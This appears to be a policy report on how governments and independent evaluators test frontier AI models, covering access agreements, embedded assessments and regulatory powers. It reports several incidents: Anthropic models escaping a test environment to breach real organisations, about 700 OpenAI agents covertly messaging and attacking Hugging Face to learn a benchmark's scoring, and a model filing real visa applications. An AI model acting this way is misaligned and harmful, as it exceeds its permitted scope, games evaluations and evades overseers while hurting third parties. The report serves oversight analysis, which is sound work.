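The American institute, now called CAISI, announced its first access agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta is not among the five companies.

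Under the three new agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and research their capabilities and security. Developers "may" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards for national security work, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). If the agreements use the same word, each company can decide whether to provide those versions.

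Neither CAISI nor the companies appear to have published the text of any of the five agreements. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many days CAISI gets with a model, who pays for the computing, whether a company can veto a publication, how easily it can withdraw, or what the renegotiation changed. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a testing schedule would show rivals when a new model was due. It's harder to see why the rules on publication and withdrawal should be secret.

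Later in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing the three new agreements without explanation, Transformer reported. The agreements seem to have survived, because two people familiar with CAISI's work said in the summer that it was still testing frontier models.

Beyond the UK's non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, UK AISI doesn't appear to have published the terms on which it receives models either.

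### What developers control

A developer can refuse to give government evaluators any access. NIST says CAISI's mandate is to "establish voluntary agreements", so CAISI cannot compel a company that refuses. When Anthropic chose UK AISI as the only foreign government body to test Mythos, the institutes in Japan, France and elsewhere had no right to demand access.

Developers also decide how early testing starts. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British institutes and several private evaluators, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. An early version gives testers more time, but the results may not hold for the version that customers get. Suppose one attempt at a simulated attack takes ten hours and an institute can run five at once. If the model succeeds in one attempt in ten,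 testers need 29 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing a success, which would take 60 hours. Five days of testing around the clock would be enough for two attack scenarios, with no time left to read what the model did.

Only the developer can supply a version of a closed model without its safeguards. Developers can also make safeguards easier to test. In 2025 OpenAI built test configurations for UK AISI and gave its testers non-public tools and design details, according to a summary in BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). This help probably saves weeks of work, but an institute that tests a specially prepared version has to trust the company's assurance that the version behaves like the product on sale.

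Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often hide the raw text from customers. A tester who can read it may see that a model recognised the test or looked for a way to cheat, which the final answer might not show. Training records can help explain where such behaviour came from. It isn't publicly clear how much of the raw reasoning or the training records the institutes routinely see. In a paper on auditing frontier AI, Brundage and many co-authors (2026) warned that outsiders lack reliable ways to verify developers' safety and security claims.

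Testing a closed model also costs money unless the developer provides free computing credits. One thorough cyber evaluation could use up most of CAISI's likely annual computing budget, so a company that gives credits helps decide how much testing happens, even if it attaches no conditions.

The right to publish is just as important for people who aren't involved in the testing. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Governments can also stop publication. In June 2026, CAISI stopped publishing its assessments on the administration's orders.

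Finally, people move between the developers and the institutes. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to work at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, went to work for Anthropic in 2025. Hiring from developers gives the institutes knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, but a tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. There is no public evidence that this has softened a government evaluation. Ties to a company can also count against someone. Collin Burns was removed from CAISI after four days, which people attributed partly to the White House's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer, according to Transformer.

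### Who pays the third-party evaluators?

Governments can turn to evaluators outside the AI companies, but these evaluators still depend on the companies for access. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations. The British government worked with METR when it began its own safety testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies gave METR non-public access and computing credits for informal pilots, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*.

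METR's standard policy is to accept such credits but not payment for its assessments. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to a METR funding update, nearly five times CAISI's funding for the year. METR probably doesn't need any one company's goodwill to stay funded, but it does need that goodwill to assess the company's unreleased models.

Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions. It has done several joint research projects with OpenAI, and in 2023 it worked with the British taskforce that became UK AISI. Irregular, a security company, tests models' cyber abilities and sells its services to developers. When OpenAI listed testers of o3 for the Future of Life Institute, it included Irregular under its former name, Pattern Labs.

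Accenture, a consulting firm, has closer business ties to the company it assesses. Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for the work, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an evaluator embedded in a developer should have no other significant business with that developer.

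Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold the company's shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but a partner that sells a developer's products has more to lose from a damaging report than a non-profit does.

In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" A government could pay the evaluator, which would deal with the financial conflict of interest. The government would gain the evaluator's skills, but probably not what the evaluator had learned at OpenAI under a confidentiality agreement, and it would still need OpenAI's permission for the next test.

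### When tests reached real companies

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed how much outsiders depend on developers when something goes wrong. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, in incidents dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

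The models were supposed to attack mock systems in a sealed environment, but a misconfiguration let them reach the open internet. A model in this position may have no reliable way to tell a practice target from a real company, so whoever sets up the test, whether the developer or a contractor, has to make sure the model can't leave the test environment.

Governments that do their own testing face this problem too. UK AISI runs the same kind of simulated attack and has published its own incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. The risk also gives developers a legitimate reason to be careful about where outsiders run a model without safeguards. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in one of which attackers stole a key for using public models, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

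The public learned of the breaches from Anthropic, roughly three months or more after the earliest one. METR has been investigating them with the company's cooperation. A regulator with no right to incident reports would have learned of the breaches only when the public did.

### Six days at OpenAI

The second incident happened in July, when OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked.

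OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, to investigate the behavior of AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of their work in unusual detail.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They and the company agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did from 26 June to 13 July, and why. They excluded how training had produced the behaviour, as well as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes. Yet by OpenAI's own account, agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. METR thinks an investigation that also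 traced root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves.

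The investigators had to ask OpenAI for data, and the first batch was incomplete. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 more or less overlapping transcripts, selected only for mentioning the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant message board activity. The check was clever, but it relied on OpenAI for both the messages and the transcripts.

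Nobody could read all this in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to do it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had been involved in the incident. Its cybersecurity filters hindered the work until OpenAI switched them off for the investigators. The investigators found that the agents made errors and showed poor judgement, and that their work was hard to check.

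OpenAI also controlled how fast they could work, first allowing them 40 million tokens a minute and eventually 400 million. If the average transcript was 5 million tokens long (OpenAI redacted the exact figures), processing all 1,300 transcripts once would take nearly three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last. The work used roughly $400,000 in free credits. Paying for those six days would have taken about 40 percent of CAISI's likely computing budget for the year.

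OpenAI could redact any non-public information before publication, except the broad terms of the engagement. It let the investigators publish only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report had more than 100. They say the published report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

They also admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and they criticise the limits on their own evidence at length. Their candour makes the report more believable. But a government institute that needs access to the same company's next model is under similar pressure, and its officials may be less free to admit it.

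### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-level" access. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic started first, and announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the arrangements whose terms are clearest.

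| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Findings without approval, after narrow redactions that it can challenge in public |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
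| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | Two reports, after redactions whose effect it can explain |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal evaluations, for six weeks | Findings on released models only, after redactions |

OpenAI's other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thought the arrangement looked like contract work.

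All of this falls short of the access Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

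Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, according to NPR's report in Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also limits what Apollo can publish from the kind of tip that often starts an investigation. Employees may hesitate to offer such tips anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of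 how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

The agreements still give outsiders more than they had a year earlier. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain an evaluation's limits publicly as essential to the agreement, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. These rights should at least stop a company from presenting a narrow check as a full one. Transluce's six weeks were due to start in early December, so its results can't appear before 2027.

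Governments get little directly from either programme. The embedded evaluators work for private organisations, and the full version of Transluce's report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Unless the companies share more, officials will read the same redacted text as the public. METR's six people at Anthropic may soon understand the company's risks better than anyone in the US government.

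### Is this kind of dependence normal?

Regulators in other industries also rely on the companies they oversee. Drug regulators mostly judge trials that the manufacturer ran. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On this view, needing a company's help doesn't compromise an evaluator.

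Defenders of voluntary access can add that cooperation gets investigators help that a legal order might not. OpenAI brought the Hugging Face investigators back twice, raised their limits tenfold and let its researchers explain confusing data during a very busy period. A company that expects its answers to end up in court may instead send thousands of documents and make its engineers available only with a lawyer present.

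Outside evaluations of AI labs differ from bank examinations in staffing and legal authority. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. The legal difference matters even more than the staffing, because a bank can't choose its examiners, limit them to seven questions or end the visit.

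Regulators can also combine cooperation with compulsion. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the METR and Redwood report posted on the forum LessWrong, wanted the sort of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after a plane crash. The NTSB relies heavily on manufacturers' engineers, but it can also issue subpoenas, and it writes its own conclusions. Manufacturers have good reason to cooperate, because the NTSB could obtain the evidence anyway.

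Testers don't need a developer's cooperation to evaluate an open-weight model, so these models offer a practical test of how much voluntary cooperation is worth. CAISI could assess GLM-5.2, for example, without Z.ai's permission. Testers can read everything such a model writes, including its reasoning, and can train away its refusals. The developer can't withdraw the model, choose the questions or redact the report. Others can also repeat the tests, which protects against a biased or careless evaluator better than any agreement.

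Some dependence remains even then. The institute has to pay for its own computing, and it still needs staff with skills that developers want. Publishing the weights doesn't reveal the training data, so testers may see that a model behaves badly without learning why. They also usually get the weights on the same day as everyone else, so if they find that the model gives real help with a biological weapon, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

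Evaluators gain most from developers' cooperation when it gives them early access and records of training, which open weights don't provide. Defenders of voluntary access are right that an institute would lose a lot without this cooperation. But most other restrictions on testing closed models, such as limits on the number of runs, the use of versions without safeguards and what testers can publish, exist because the developer controls access, not because they are technically necessary. Some protect trade secrets or keep dangerous models contained, but an institute with no legal right to access has to accept the rest too or risk not getting the next model.

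## Does technical advice inside government change decisions on frontier models?

An institute that gains access to a company's models still has to persuade the officials who decide what to do about them. In 2026 the US government made several unusual decisions about frontier models, some only days apart. There are public documents for a few, but most of what outsiders know about how officials reached these decisions comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

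### Claude Mythos and the four-day director

According to Mitchell, Anthropic allowed only about 40 organisations to use Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was so good at hacking. The US administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, but the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what the model could do to the financial system. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), which relied partly on unnamed sources, reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns and that this helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Wiles is a political strategist who had rarely dealt with AI policy.

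In the same month, CAISI got a new director, Collin Burns, but he was removed four days later. The Commerce Department said publicly only that it had selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarises a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Accounts disagree about whether Burns had properly started, since Mitchell's sources said he was still being onboarded.

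The government was in a legal fight with Anthropic, so it had some reason to hesitate before putting a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing the company's models. But it could have kept Burns away from Anthropic's models and let him run the rest of the testing. If the Post is right, officials treated his time at a frontier developer as disqualifying, although few people learn to test frontier models anywhere else.

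In May the Commerce Department took down its web text on CAISI's three newest testing agreements. The testing itself apparently went on.

### What the June order does

The White House had an executive order on frontier models ready in late May and had invited AI executives to the signing, but abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he didn't want the government to slow innovation. He signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

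The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three main provisions on frontier models:

- **A classified benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 60 days to develop a secret process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold.
- **Designation.** The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and Pentagon officials.
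- **Early access.** A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water.

This review is voluntary, though people often describe it as mandatory. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeats the point. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule, but the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that companies that stay out could find it harder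 to win government contracts.

The government can get a model up to 30 days before trusted partners do, and they may get it well before the public. If a developer planned to give a model to electricity companies on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, two months before the public release.

An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Thirty days may be enough for a focused test. The institute in the earlier example, which needs 60 hours of computing to check one simulated attack properly, could check 12 different attacks in a full 30 days of computing, but its staff would also need time to read the results.

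The order gives technical experts a formal decision, because the NSA, which designates models, has many specialists in breaking into computers. But it doesn't mention CAISI. NIST's director is consulted on the design of the benchmark and the framework, but isn't among the officials the NSA must consult before designating a model. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave dangerous help with biological weapons could fall below it.

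Because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and nobody outside government can comment on the criteria, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out. The framework does let a developer ask whether its model qualifies.

### The order to stop publishing

About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. According to Gizmodo's summary, one of them was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The government does not appear to have released any written instruction, but the Associated Press found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing research. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre.

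### Taking Mythos and Fable offline

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming any licensing of AI models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls against two of them. In a letter seen by Reuters, he told Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, and to stop foreign nationals from using them. The administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could get hold of the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), which cites Reuters.

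Anthropic took both models offline. A company that can't tell which of its customers are foreign nationals has few other ways to comply. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the shutdown lasted 19 days, so it ended around 1 July.

Lutnick's letter was consistent with the June order, because the order's disclaimer applies only to its section on frontier models and export controls rest on other laws. The review is voluntary, but the government has other powers over developers. In Axios's view, the letter had effectively created a licensing regime that could later extend to other companies.

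It is much less clear who wanted the restrictions and why. Axios reported that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's AI adviser until March. It gives Lutnick a smaller part, but Axios described him as the man of the moment and quoted an unnamed senior official praising him for "fixing a problem". The disagreement is not surprising, because the sources for such accounts often work for one of the rivals.

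CAISI had some part in this. Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But Politico's list of seven officials who weighed in on the response, which Transformer repeats, includes nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but according to Transformer, it was Bessent and Wiles who then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

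The restrictions may still have had a technical basis. CAISI's tests may have supported them or shown that the fears were exaggerated, but outsiders can't compare the decision with the evidence because CAISI had stopped publishing.

### GPT-5.6

The government also intervened in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer. De Mooy reports that for two weeks only a limited set of approved organisations could use the model, and nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. The administration then approved a wider release. According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved in both the delay and the approval.

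Less is public about GPT-5.6 than about Mythos. No letter or order seems to have been published, and it isn't clear which official asked for the delay or what would have led the government to refuse. De Mooy thinks the process had no legal basis and rested only on government pressure and the companies' judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She may be right, but an outside critic can't see what OpenAI and the government told each other.

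### Who knew and who decided

The table separates what documents and named officials establish from what rests on unnamed sources or second-hand reports.

| Decision | On the record | Reported, mostly from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing Burns | Commerce selected Fall | White House objected to Burns's work for Anthropic |
| June order | Full text: NSA designates models and NIST is consulted on the design | Earlier draft allowed 90 days |
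| Halt to publication | No written instruction released | Cairncross and others gave the instruction |
| Restricting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Lutnick signed the letter, which Reuters saw | CAISI tested the model; several officials and business leaders shaped the decision |
| Restoring access | Access resumed after 19 days | Bessent and Wiles pressed for it |
| Delaying GPT-5.6 | Limited release for two weeks | CAISI had only a peripheral role |

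In all the reporting on these decisions, the most influential people ran finance, trade and White House politics. That is not improper, since a ban on foreign users affects allies, trade and other companies, and evaluators have no special authority on those subjects. But officials also had to know whether the models could do what the officials feared, and how much harder the safeguards made it. CAISI employs people who can answer these questions, but no public account identifies a decision on Mythos, Fable or GPT-5.6 that CAISI's answers changed.

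Some of the reasons are institutional. Transformer notes that no law requires officials or companies to listen to CAISI. Two advisers closer to the president were also planning to leave. Sriram Krishnan, a senior AI adviser, planned to go by the end of June, while no date was reported for Cairncross's head of policy. Axios said the policy head's departure would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. Axios's unnamed sources also said that Cairncross and Bessent disagreed about whether the Treasury had become too involved.

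### What the government has built since

Chris Fall resigned as head of CAISI in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. By then the White House had announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, but had not named CAISI among the agencies developing it, according to PYMNTS (*US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*).

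The voluntary testing framework met its deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process was "productive". His statement is the best public evidence that the framework is in use, but it comes from a company with a product to launch and doesn't show whether the review changed anything.

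On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of OPM and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. None of the four leaders is from CAISI. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

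The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to make recommendations, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They are therefore due in mid-February 2027. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account. Instead, it commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's council of science and technology advisers, on which Sacks now sits. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", so it should look at dangers that the June benchmark leaves out.

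The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Anthropic reported the incident itself. The Force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately and asked Michael to design a reporting process. Two days after the meeting, Clayton said mandatory reporting was under consideration (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026).

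Technical staff did contribute voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, which NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after the Force's first meeting. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can evidently still publish advice to companies, even though CAISI's findings about particular models stay private.

### Secret testing or published results?

The administration has said little about why CAISI shouldn't publish. It argues that security agencies should be in charge because new AI capabilities raise national security problems, which agencies and companies have to handle together. A columnist in Semafor's *View* made a fuller argument for secrecy. He argued that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the framework's real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. In his view, that knowledge is useful for attack and defence, and the government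 would want to keep it private.

Secrecy also keeps the tests from attackers and developers who could exploit them, and the NSA could hardly put some of what it knows about real attacks into a public test.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked in a letter of 26 June for CAISI to resume publishing its research on frontier models. He praised CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and argued that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He did not object to the NSA's role. He called the agency's expertise "world-class" and wanted CAISI to work alongside it and to publish "to the extent possible". He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and copied Bessent, Lutnick, Wiles and the NSA's director (Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

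Budd's argument is strongest for open-weight models like DeepSeek's. Hostile governments can test those themselves, so it is American businesses that lose when CAISI withholds its findings. The argument is weaker for an unreleased American model with an unrepaired flaw. In that case, CAISI could publish after the repair or leave out the method.

De Mooy suggests a compromise taken from export controls. For decades the government has published the encryption strength or computer performance at which its export rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing a rough description of the abilities that trigger a review. This seems right, and the government could also publish the timetable and the kinds of result that would delay a release.

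Publishing the advice can also give it more influence. If CAISI published a report finding that a model posed little extra danger and the Commerce Department restricted the model anyway, someone would have to explain why. An official can ignore a private report without Congress or the press finding out.

### The British comparison

UK AISI can't block a release either, but according to Transformer it has more influence across government than CAISI. It contributes to regulators' work and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre. In July 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Adam Beaumont, its former interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A finding about a new model can therefore reach Downing Street and the security agencies without passing through several departments.

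UK AISI has good connections, but Transformer doesn't give an example of a minister who decided differently because of its advice. Its best-documented effects are on companies, which have repaired safeguards after its tests. The directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about safety techniques in November, the same month he called for global action on AI. His call was consistent with their advice, but he may have held that view already. Officials' advice to British ministers is usually confidential, so it could have changed a decision without leaving any public trace.

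Britain also hasn't faced the same kind of choice. Its ministers did not have to decide whether to take Mythos 5 offline, because an American company controls the model and the American government intervened first. UK AISI's influence might look weaker if acting on its findings risked losing a large investment or starting a quarrel with Washington.

CAISI may also be moving closer to the White House. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to an office there, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Some people hope this will bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. UK AISI's closeness to Downing Street carries some of the same risk. But the institute still publishes results on named models such as Mythos, so outsiders can compare some of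 its findings with what ministers do.

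## Can regulators check what frontier developers tell them?

UK AISI can test unreleased American models only because the developers let it. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, doesn't need their permission. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has let the office demand documents from a developer, order access to a model, and fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. To use these powers well, the office needs staff who know what to ask for and can tell when an answer is wrong.

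### Who works at the AI Office

The EU AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July 2026, but only about half worked in the two teams most relevant to checking developers' claims. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that 34 people worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had earlier told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). On either figure, the unit probably has between 20 and 40 people who could run or judge a technical test, compared with more than 100 at UK AISI.

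If ten developers each released four advanced models a year, a unit of 38 people would have less than one person-year for each model, even counting its managers' time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that the office should therefore concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible, though it means accepting what most other developers report without checking it.

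Pay makes hiring harder. In autumn 2025 the office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap with the top of UK AISI's ordinary scale (about $195,000), but technical staff at the leading companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's rule of hiring only EU citizens may be an even bigger handicap, since UK AISI can hire people from almost anywhere for many technical jobs. The Commission is also under some pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates find other work while they wait. At least two of the office's staff left for UK AISI in 2025.

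The office has still recruited some strong people, including researchers from Oxford, Google and UK AISI. It also found a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, though more than a year and a half after applications closed.

The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If it gets them all and puts them in these two teams, the teams will have about 110 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

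Outside experts can fill some of the gap. In June the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field. The panel can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint panel members or other outside experts to test a model.

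Finding independent testers will be harder than finding advisers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to consider any contract an expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic. The rule could count against the outsiders who know these models best, though it doesn't exclude them automatically.

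### What the office can demand

The office usually starts by requesting information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The developer must hand over the documents the Act requires it to keep, along with anything else the office needs to judge whether the developer is complying.

If the documents aren't enough, the office can test the model itself. The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for access to the model's weights, source code and the computers that run it. That access can include everything the developer's own employees have. Apollo and Transluce had to negotiate for much less access at OpenAI.

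Two provisions of the regulation address problems that voluntary testers have run into. The Commission can specify how fast the model has to run, so a company can't slow down an evaluation by rationing computing power. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, which keeps the questions secret.

The office's powers have limits. Developers don't need its approval before they release a model. Companies generally have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

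The Commission can fine a company that breaches the rules on general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

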